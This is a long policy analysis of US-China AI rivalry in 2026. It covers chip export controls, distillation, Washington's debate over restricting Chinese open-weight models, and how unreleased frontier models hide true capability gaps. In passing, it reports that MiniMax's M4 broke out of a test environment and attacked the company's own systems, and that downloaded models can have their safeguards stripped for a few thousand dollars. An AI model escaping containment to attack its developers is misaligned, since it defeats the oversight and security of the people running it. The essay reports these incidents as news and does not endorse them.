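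The best data on efficiency come from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing, such as compressing models. They also counted how often developers copied, or forked, public code projects for language models. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among projects associated with China and by 0.012 among American ones.

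The difference between the two countries is large, but 0.143 extra forks a week is only about one per project every seven weeks. Copying code is also very different from training a frontier model. The shift in research is hard to attribute to the controls because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after them, which gave researchers everywhere new reasons to make language models cheaper. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, offers another explanation for the efficiency, which is that sharing models and methods openly lets Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier despite having fewer chips.

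Even if the controls did make Chinese engineers more efficient, they may still have slowed them down. Suppose a model's quality depends on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If controls cut a laboratory's computing to a fifth of what it would have had, and scarcity doubles its efficiency (both numbers are invented), then

effective computing = 1/5 × 2 = 40 percent of what it would have been without controls

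The export controls would have backfired only if they had made DeepSeek more than five times as efficient. R1 showed what DeepSeek achieved under the controls, but we can't observe what it would have built without them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prominent case for tightening export controls on chips in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the industry's falling costs. He argued that developers spend such savings on smarter models, so efficiency does not reduce their demand for chips. In his view, AI smarter than almost all people would need millions of chips, and export controls could decide whether China had enough.

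By July 2026 Chinese models were closer to American ones than this argument might have suggested. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei explained that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets China partly evade the chip controls and come within a few months of the American frontier. But he still held that China could not overtake the United States without American chips, because its own chip production is limited.

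Adding distillation makes the argument harder to refute, because a Chinese model that is far behind would mean the controls are working, and one that is close would mean somebody has got around them. The argument is still testable, because China should fall further behind if the November 2026 measures against smuggled chips and distillation succeed. Its conclusion also doesn't fully follow from its premises. China could fail to overtake the United States but stay only two months behind, and a two-month lead might be worth little to the American military.

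*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders say a shortage of computing power leaves their country about two years behind. That gap is much longer than any recent estimate based on released models. The founders may be thinking of what they could build next, and they have an interest in persuading Beijing to help them get more chips.

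In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the U.S. strategy of leading with frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The argument over chips can obscure this problem. Even if chip controls keep China's best model behind America's, companies around the world could still build their products on Chinese models.

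### Decisions after the releases

The table gives a judgement of how much the Chinese releases contributed to each decision.

| Decision | Reason given | Part played by the releases |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices, 2025 and 2026 | Data reaching China, security flaws | Caused them, by making DeepSeek popular |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | Probably sped it up |
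| Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, December 2025 | American jobs and revenue | None visible |
| AI Action Plan's support for open models, July 2025 | Open models could become global standards | Probably strengthened it |
| AI Action Plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese models | Censorship and Communist Party talking points | Probably caused it |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Wider access, "democratic AI rails" | Sped it up |
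| Push to restrict Chinese models, July 2026 | Security, distillation | Revived older plans |
| Industry letter on open weights, July 2026 | Competition, access, security | Caused it, through the threatened restrictions |

Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices less than two weeks after R1's release, and in February 2025 three South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers. According to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), the ministries were worried about data collection and leaks. Few officials would have installed a mediocre Chinese chatbot, though it would have raised the same worries.

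The main American order took much longer. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security dated the order July 24, 2026, and published it on October 20. The order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but they can request exceptions. A December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

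The order does not estimate how advanced DeepSeek's models are. The main reason it gives is that prompts typed into DeepSeek's apps go to servers in China, where the authorities have wide powers to access them. However, it also bans other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. An American company that runs V4-Pro on its own servers sends nothing to DeepSeek, so only the order's other argument applies, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

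The chip rules show that a release does little to determine the direction of policy, since officials both tightened and loosened them after R1 came out. The Biden administration announced its last major chip rule on January 13, 2025, a week before R1, so that rule could not have been a response. Later that month the leaders of the House select committee on China cited DeepSeek when they asked for curbs on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock, but reversed course in July. In December the president said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules accordingly.

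President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan three days after R1's release, before the stock market fell, so R1 probably did not cause the plan as a whole. The finished plan said open models had "geostrategic value" because companies and researchers abroad might adopt them as standards. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points, which would have had little purpose if few people used those models. CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek and Moonshot came partly from this instruction, so the Chinese releases helped create the evidence that Americans now use to judge them.

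OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of models with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, on August 5, 2025. The company said that open models made in the United States would help expand "democratic AI rails" (quoted in Awesome Capital, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that month that without such a release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He said this was a large factor in the decision, though not the only one.

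### What Washington considered in 2026

Parts of the government had wanted to restrict Chinese models long before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

- adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist
- a public warning from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office
- an order making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches
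- Commerce Department rules using its powers over supply chains

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four. In June 2026 a multi-agency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). On July 8, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported a renewed push against Chinese models in American business. K3 came out eight days later, US time, and gave supporters of restrictions a new argument after some of their opponents had left the White House.

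American AI policy was already under strain. In June the Commerce Department had required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the episode showed other countries how suddenly they could lose access to American AI. They recommend open-weight models as one of several protections, but warn that these models are politically exposed too. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, lists the questions this left for officials: how tightly to control American models, whether to restrict Chinese ones at home, and how to get other countries to use American technology.

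Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

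A blacklist alone might have changed less than its supporters hoped. The Entity List restricts what Americans can export to a company, and an American company that downloads a Chinese model is not exporting anything. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025, yet one of its models was still among the five most used on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Axios. Listing a developer could still scare off its customers and make chips harder for it to buy. A ban on hosting would have had more effect, because few companies own enough chips to run K3 themselves, but it could not have removed copies already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

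### The open letter

Twenty-five companies and groups published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24. The letter argues that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers control their own data. It accepts that nobody can recall published weights, but argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models concentrate risk in a few companies. It also defends distillation as a common technique, while calling unlawful copying from closed models a legitimate concern.

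Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3's debut triggered the campaign. The letter does not name K3 or China. It calls for a strong American open ecosystem, not protection for Chinese models, but its warning against "premature restrictions" would cover those models too.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter at the start. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading makers of closed models, had not. Google and OpenAI signed within three days, but Anthropic never did. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories. In the July statement, Amodei rejected a ban, saying that legitimate American businesses were unlikely to misuse a model. But he disagreed with the letter about safety, and doubted that broad access would help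 defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. He wanted the government to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Smaller companies made a blunter case about cost. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (Li, 2026) describes a separate July letter in which 179 technology founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open models, including foreign ones. Li's main example is Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4 and cut the cost of running its models by 90 percent. Li writes for Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, but the company's founder had told the same story to the American broadcaster NPR.

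The administration backed away from the toughest measures and turned to making American models more competitive. The New York Times attributed the change to protests from Silicon Valley. Diplomacy probably played a part too, since Xi Jinping was due to visit in September and the administration had already shelved the June blacklist for diplomatic reasons.

### What had been decided by December

In August the White House finished a voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful models before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that, by its own terms, the scheme should not restrict open models after their release, and that officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not blacklisted anyone over distillation.

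By late November the DeepSeek order was the only major federal restriction on using Chinese models to come from the year's debate, and it left private companies and individuals free to use them. Officials were considering a milder step, requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), this was meant to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. In September Reuters had found that the government itself was using one of Alibaba's models to run the search on a federal website for proposed regulations.

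On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They had begun the investigation in April, three months before K3, which then gave them more material for their case. The report compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. It recommends further steps, including building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running and penalizing those who extract abilities from American models.

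The committees describe Chinese models as nearly as good as American ones, but also say much of China's apparent progress depends on American models. Both can be true, since a copied model can be as dangerous as an original. The first finding is a reason to watch who uses Chinese models, while the second is a reason for Washington to concentrate on cutting off China's access to American ones.

The report also says Washington can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main evidence is an American developer's finding that a new Z.ai model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. That gap is only a month shorter than the one Washington had assumed. The more important change is that anyone can download the Z.ai model and, according to the committees, remove its safeguards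 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

### Who gains from each reading

OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in the summer of 2026, at valuations that depended on frontier AI staying scarce and expensive. Restricting cheap Chinese models would have helped them. The New York Times reported that both had pushed for a restriction, and a source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban. His denial is somewhat more credible because Anthropic would have profited from one, but he does support chip controls and action against distillation, which would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

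The signatories also stood to gain. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and publishes its own models partly to increase demand for those chips. It also wants to sell chips to China, so it benefits if people conclude that the export controls have failed. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers on which customers run open models. DoorDash and SpaceX signed while the House committees were investigating DoorDash and Anysphere, a company SpaceX had bought, for using Kimi. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

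People with no financial stake can still be committed to a conclusion. McGuire kept calling for tighter chip controls and Sacks kept opposing heavy regulation, whether Chinese models looked weaker or stronger. Neither is necessarily wrong, but policymakers can learn little about a new model from someone who would give the same advice whatever it could do. They would learn more by asking both sides, before the next major release, what result would change their minds.

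## What a release leaves out: stronger models kept closed

On November 20, 2026, the day the House committees published their report, MiniMax published a set of attacks on encryption schemes. Most came from a model that nobody outside the company could download or use online, so no published estimate of China's lag could have included it. American laboratories also have unreleased models, so a lag calculated from releases can be too large or too small.

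### From public lag to internal lag

The size of the error depends on how long each country's developers wait before release. Rearranging the earlier relation between public and internal lag, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower, gives

internal lag = public lag + US release delay − Chinese release delay

Suppose Chinese laboratories release comparable models 4 months after American ones, and American laboratories hold models back for 6 months before release while Chinese ones do so for 1 (all invented figures). The internal lag is then 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 months. If the American delay is instead 1 month and the Chinese delay 6, the internal lag is 4 + 1 − 6 = −1 month, so China had a comparable model a month before the United States, even though public comparisons show it 4 months behind.

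With its public models four months behind American ones, China is ahead in private only if its developers hold models back more than four months longer than American developers do.

The delays are measured for a level of capability rather than a particular model. If a company never releases a model, the delay ends when someone in the same country releases another that is just as good. The delay also depends on what counts as access. Moonshot AI scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for July 27, so the delay was about ten days longer for a ministry that needed the weights than for a subscriber to the online service.

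A delay in release hides more capability when progress is faster. CAISI's scores for American models rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, a laboratory that held its models back for six months would have unreleased models about 325 points ahead of its published ones, with six times the odds of solving a given task. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would be 650 points and the odds would be about 35 times as high.

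Public indexes mostly leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public benchmark results, according to *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, and an unreleased model usually has few or none.

### What silence should mean

Developers rarely say how long they have had a model, so outsiders have to interpret their silence. Economists usually begin analyzing this kind of silence with two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both are about a seller who can prove a product's quality and wants buyers to think highly of it.

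In the AI version of this argument, observers initially think a laboratory's model is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100. If every laboratory stays silent, observers expect a quality of 50, so any laboratory with a model above 50 gains by proving its quality. Once those laboratories have done so, observers expect the remaining models to be below 50, or 25 on average, and laboratories with models between 25 and 50 gain by doing the same. This continues until only the laboratory with the worst possible model has nothing to gain, and observers can treat silence as proof of weakness.

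A country with no strong public model may still have a strong closed one. The reasoning above rules this out only by assuming that laboratories can prove their capability without giving anything up, that observers know there is something to prove, and that every laboratory wants to look strong.

Robert Verrecchia dropped the first assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose disclosure costs a laboratory the equivalent of 20 points, perhaps because competitors learn from it. If all laboratories below some threshold t stay silent, observers expect t/2 from a silent one. At the threshold, speaking and silence are equally attractive:

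t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

Laboratories below 40 keep quiet, and observers rate them at 20. If disclosure costs 50 points, the threshold is 100 and nobody discloses anything.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) keeps disclosure free, but observers cannot tell whether a silent firm has any information. Suppose half of all laboratories are still training their models and do not know how good they will be, so the best guess for those is 50. A laboratory with a poor result can then stay silent and pass for one that is still training. The threshold is the average quality of everyone who is silent:

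t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100), so t ≈ 41

In both models silence no longer proves the worst, but the laboratories that choose it are still the weaker ones. A strong laboratory hides only if disclosure costs it more than it costs a weak one. That is plausible in AI, where the most capable models are the most dangerous to publish and the most useful to competitors. Suppose laboratories above 80 never disclose, for safety reasons, and disclosure is free for the rest. The silent group then contains everyone above 80, who average 90, and everyone below t:

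t = (t × t/2 + 20 × 90) ÷ (t + 20), so t ≈ 43

Observers' average estimate for a silent laboratory should be 43, but its model is either below 43 or above 80. A defence ministry that planned for 43 would be preparing for a level of capability that the laboratory doesn't have.

A lab may also be silent because it has nothing to announce. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that limits on chips and distillation may push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 into 2027, and that Moonshot thinks the interval between its major releases could double. If these labs announce nothing in early 2027, a shortage of chips would explain it at least as well as a secret model.

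### When states hide what they have

Governments, unlike the sellers in these models, sometimes prefer to look weaker than they are. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), study military capabilities that work only while they are secret. Revealing one may impress a rival, but the rival may then find a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that a state in a long peacetime competition gains politically from revealing such a capability to its rival. It is more likely to do so when the capability might be duplicated and when the rival's ability to respond is in doubt. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, presents the article as a challenge to earlier scholars, who mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal these capabilities.

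How much a state loses by revealing an AI ability depends on whether rivals can counter it. A rival has no obvious countermeasure to a model that writes good software, so a state loses little by showing one. But knowledge of an undiscovered flaw in a rival's networks is worth much less once the rival repairs it. A government would therefore probably be willing to disclose high coding scores but protective of hacking results, even when both come from the same model.

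Publishing a model's weights gives away more than the revelations Green and Long had in mind. A navy can show that it has a quiet submarine without giving one away, but publishing a model gives the capability to every rival. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated a related risk, the spread of technology after a state reveals it. A state that wants to impress others without sharing its AI can publish a model's results and keep the weights, as companies in both countries did in late 2026.

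A state may also reveal a hidden capability suddenly. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons to do this in a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. If the state had concealed its best model for a year, revealing it could quickly close a large apparent gap in capability.

### Chinese models that are closed, late or weakened

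Foreign testers can still use many of the models that Chinese companies keep closed, because customers can access them through a service. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* listed Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo, Tencent's main Hunyuan models and ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 as closed.

According to Digital Today, Alibaba had kept its trillion-parameter model closed since September 2025. In 2026 it also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, which was then the highest-scoring Chinese language model on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. The downloadable Qwen3.6 models, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, were less capable.

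ByteDance has published even less of its main work. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists narrower open releases from the company, such as a model that reads computer screens, a coding model and a set of test questions. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. A foreign ministry that judged ByteDance by downloads of its open models would learn almost nothing about the system behind Doubao.

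ChinaTalk argued that Chinese developers kept stronger models closed because they had less investment and so needed paying customers more. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk expected open releases to continue mainly from developers a little behind the Chinese frontier. That forecast looked too pessimistic by the autumn, after Moonshot had published K3 and Alibaba had published an open version of Qwen3.8-Max.

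AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) named six models, from MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and the Mimo team, whose weights were still unpublished in early April. It claimed that the companies were making strikingly similar promises to publish later, but quoted none of them, and suggested pressure from regulators, a change of strategy or coordination as possible reasons. A general order to stop releasing weights seems unlikely, since DeepSeek released V4 and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 later that month. Alibaba's split between small open models and large closed ones fits the commercial explanation better.

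MiniMax provides the best evidence of a Chinese model that outsiders could not test. The company calls it an "internal-only research model". In one test, the model attacked Waterfall-256, a hash function (a method of computing a short fingerprint for a message) from an old US standards competition. Its attack produced two different messages with the same fingerprint in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. Earlier researchers had only theoretical attacks. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that the company also recovered 94 private keys in a public code-breaking challenge, 55 of them with no previously published solution.

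Anyone can run the attack code, so these results are an index of ability in Jervis's sense. It is less clear how much of that ability is the model's and how much is the researchers'. MiniMax says the model produced most of the findings and the company's researchers organised and verified them, but outsiders cannot check how much help the model had. The attacks do not affect the main encryption standards in everyday use.

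Two weeks later, on December 4, MiniMax launched M4 with weakened hacking skills. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that vetted research institutions can get a full version. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) describes the recipients as a limited set of institutions inside China. A foreign tester who runs the public version will therefore underestimate MiniMax's hacking capability, the area that security agencies care about most. MiniMax said it strengthened its own systems after M4 broke out of a test environment and attacked them. Moonshot had already said it reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before release.

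DeepSeek may soon withhold weights as a matter of policy. On December 3 it published rules that require separate approvals for offering a model online and releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will rate each model's risk in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

| DeepSeek's rating in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
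|---|---|
| L1: weaker than the best open model | Standard procedure |
| L2: at least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Safety measures, tests without the service's filters, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3: at least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below critical thresholds, as well as the committee's approval |

These rules discourage disclosure of strong models more than weak ones, as in the example where laboratories above 80 stay silent. They also give outsiders a new clue, because a model that DeepSeek offers online for months without publishing the weights may have reached the top rating in some dangerous field. But DeepSeek could also be protecting its revenue, and it has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, so outsiders will find it hard to tell why it withheld the weights.

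### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

ChinaTalk's July 2026 scenario *China's Mythos Moment* describes what would happen after GLM 6, a fictional model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, matched Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with exceptional hacking skills.

In the first scenario, Z.ai posts the weights within hours of announcing the model. Security specialists then discover that it can find unknown flaws as well as Mythos can. Beijing cannot recall the released model, and it reviews later models more strictly.

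The second scenario copies Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Ministries and large state companies use GLM 6 to repair their own systems, while China's intelligence service looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Other Chinese companies wait months for access, and the public gets a weakened model.

In the third scenario, the security services keep the full model for the state, and Z.ai publishes a deliberately weakened one. Foreigners hear only rumours until less-prepared countries start suffering attacks.

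| ChinaTalk writer | Open release | Staged access | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The writers disagreed less than the table suggests. In both of the last two columns, the state has a better model than the public for at least some months, and each writer's figures for those columns add up to between 55 and 80 percent.

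Jordan argued that open release brings China diffuse benefits, such as good publicity, while the harm falls on a security establishment that does not want to share hacking tools. But the crackdown on technology companies had taught Xi that the state could not produce AI breakthroughs alone, so full nationalisation was unlikely. Aqib took open release more seriously because Moonshot had just launched K3 without visible interference. Lily doubted that the Party would restrict a technology it was counting on to raise productivity.

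Irene Zhang pointed to China's record of secret strategic projects, including its early nuclear weapons programme and the industrial cities it built in remote regions under Mao. A model is easier to hide than a factory, because nobody has a confident estimate of China's total computing power, and satellite images of data centres do not show which chips are inside or how busy they are. A secret project would also not stand out among the many companies training AI.

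Star AI researchers are harder to hide because China has few of them, they know each other, and many have worked abroad. The government may be wary of giving them secret work, but it has hardly anyone else to ask. That is why the third scenario has the state absorb part of Z.ai instead of founding its own laboratory.

The official signals were consistent with any of these outcomes. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing had not yet decided. Xi made four points on AI in his July speech, with openness first and "security and controllability" second. The draft export rules of October leaned towards openness, as they would give open releases automatic licences.

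By December, parts of two scenarios had come true. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, and anyone could download it, much as in the first scenario. MiniMax's arrangement for M4 resembles the second, except that a company announced it. Neither development rules out the third scenario, which also includes weakened public models. Zhang thought a secret model was the most likely outcome and added that outsiders would never find out about it.

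### What American laboratories have held back

American companies kept strong models private well before Mythos. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be released for months. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, described such models as both America's greatest technological advantage and an overlooked vulnerability.

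Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of the delay between a company having a model and the public getting one as capable. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 for selected partners only, and first released Claude Fable about two months later. If Fable was as capable as Mythos Preview, the public waited about two months plus however long Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it. If Fable was weaker, the delay was longer. The selected partners had a shorter wait, so the length of the delay depends on whether they count as outsiders.

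Mythos was not the only case. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that developers released several models only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026.

In October OpenAI published mathematics from a model it had not released. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, reported that about 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. A proof that passes such a check is as hard to fake as a working program, so it gives outsiders evidence about a model they cannot run. But a foreign government cannot learn from it how well the model hacks networks or writes software, or how many attempts failed.

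The cryptography findings of December have the strongest outside support. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency called for an immediate move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, citing undisclosed discoveries by AI companies, and that the White House acknowledged the discoveries the same day. It also reports that on December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly confirmed they had found weaknesses in encryption already in use, and said they were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods. *Encryption warning* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), citing the BBC, reports that unreleased models at both companies had found the weaknesses.

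Only a small circle of people can check the discoveries, but a bluff would have been risky. The NSA was asking governments and companies to replace working systems, and it would lose credibility if the weaknesses turned out to be trivial. The episode also closely fits the trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal?* The announcement signaled to China that American laboratories had a powerful ability, but it also prompted everyone, including China, to adopt the countermeasure. The companies kept secret the part that a rival could have used immediately.

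MiniMax did almost the opposite. It published its attack code but withheld the model. Publishing the code carried little risk because the broken schemes protect very little.

### Which hidden margin is better documented

The evidence that companies keep stronger models closed is firmer for the United States than for China. The American evidence covers more than a year, two leading companies and several fields, and part of it comes from a government agency with its own expertise. For China, the firm evidence of a wholly internal model comes from one company, MiniMax, and covers one field. That model may also have been an early or unrestricted version of M4, since MiniMax says M4 can break published encryption schemes too. If so, MiniMax released the model within weeks of describing it, but without some of its skills.

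American companies talk about unreleased models to impress customers and investors, and their employees talk to reporters. A secret Chinese state model would leave much less public evidence, so the better documentation of American models does not prove a larger margin.

Most Chinese developers are still unlikely to delay releases for long, because they need customers and publicity, and a laboratory short of chips can hardly spare them to train a frontier model that it then leaves unused. If American developers typically held models back for two months and Chinese developers for two weeks, a Chinese lag of four months in public releases would mean an internal lag of five and a half. Both delays are guesses based on a few cases. In that example, Chinese developers would have to hold models back for six months to be level with American ones internally, and no public evidence suggests that they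 do.

MiniMax and Moonshot have both said that their public models are weaker at hacking than they could be. Neither has published how much weaker, so testers should treat those models' results as a minimum estimate of what the companies can build.

### Traces of a hidden model

A country's chip supply limits what it could be hiding, but estimates of that supply rarely reveal a secret model. The top and bottom of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site alone differ by 105,000 H100-equivalents. That difference is enough to hide a training run, since that many chips could supply the 8.2 million chip-hours in the lower estimate for training K3 in a little over three days. Analysts can rule out a secret project that would need most of the country's chips, but not one the size of the models that companies already publish.

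Companies sometimes disclose information that limits how much stronger their unreleased models could be. In its post on M4, MiniMax calls the model "the most intelligent model we have ever trained". If that is true, the company had no better model overall on launch day. MiniMax also says that it ran into power limits on several kinds of chip, that memory was a main constraint, and that reinforcement learning and evaluation take 30 to 40 percent of its research computing. A company in that position has little capacity for a second frontier model. However, the post's title presents M4 as a frontier model built with limited computing, and stressing the shortage makes that achievement look greater.

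Hiring is probably the best place to look for signs of a Chinese state project, for the reason Zhang gives. If several well-known researchers left their companies within months of each other, stopped publishing and stopped attending conferences abroad, analysts would have reason to investigate. In ChinaTalk's third scenario, researchers who work for the state have to surrender their passports. A few departures alone would be weak evidence, since people also leave to found start-ups or because they are tired.

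A paper can reveal a hidden model when its results are too good for any public model to have produced. OpenAI's mathematics and MiniMax's attacks both revealed one this way, but only because the companies wanted readers to know. A laboratory under orders to keep quiet would not publish such results, though its public research might still show what it was working on a year earlier, as Kimi Linear did for K3.

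Changes in a service are harder to conceal, because thousands of customers notice them. Grubbs heard from colleagues in academic cryptography that leading models were refusing requests they would have accepted a few weeks earlier. A sudden refusal in one narrow field suggests that the developer has learned something about it. Shortages are more ambiguous. Scientific American attributed Moonshot's halt in subscriptions to overwhelming demand, but a company that had moved its chips to a secret project would look much the same. To tell the two apart, analysts would also need to know how many customers the company was serving.

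## Whether visible capability calms or sharpens a rivalry

Governments that know each other's strength are less likely to fall for a bluff or panic over a threat that isn't there. But developers who learn that a competitor is close behind may hurry and cut their safety work to stay ahead. Political scientists and AI researchers have studied both effects, mostly with game theory, and open release only partly fits the assumptions of their models.

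### Miscalculation and false alarms

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) observes that war destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off. Countries may still fail to reach one if they disagree about who would win. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 10 of value for each (invented numbers). A thinks it would win 70 percent of the time, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and demands at least that. B thinks it would win 60 percent of the time, so it expects 60 − 10 = 50 and will concede no more than the other 50, which leaves no settlement both would accept. If both knew that A's true chance was 55 percent, any settlement that gave A between 45 and 65 would suit both better than fighting.

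Two rival countries can't resolve their uncertainty about each other's AI capability by talking, because each gains from exaggerating its strength. Evidence that is hard to fake can help, such as an openly released model that the other side can test.

Ignorance of a rival's weakness can be just as harmful. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the remark to show how uncertainty about a rival can drive a race. Better information may also come too late. American agencies had corrected their estimate of Soviet missiles by 1961, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 of its own by 1965.

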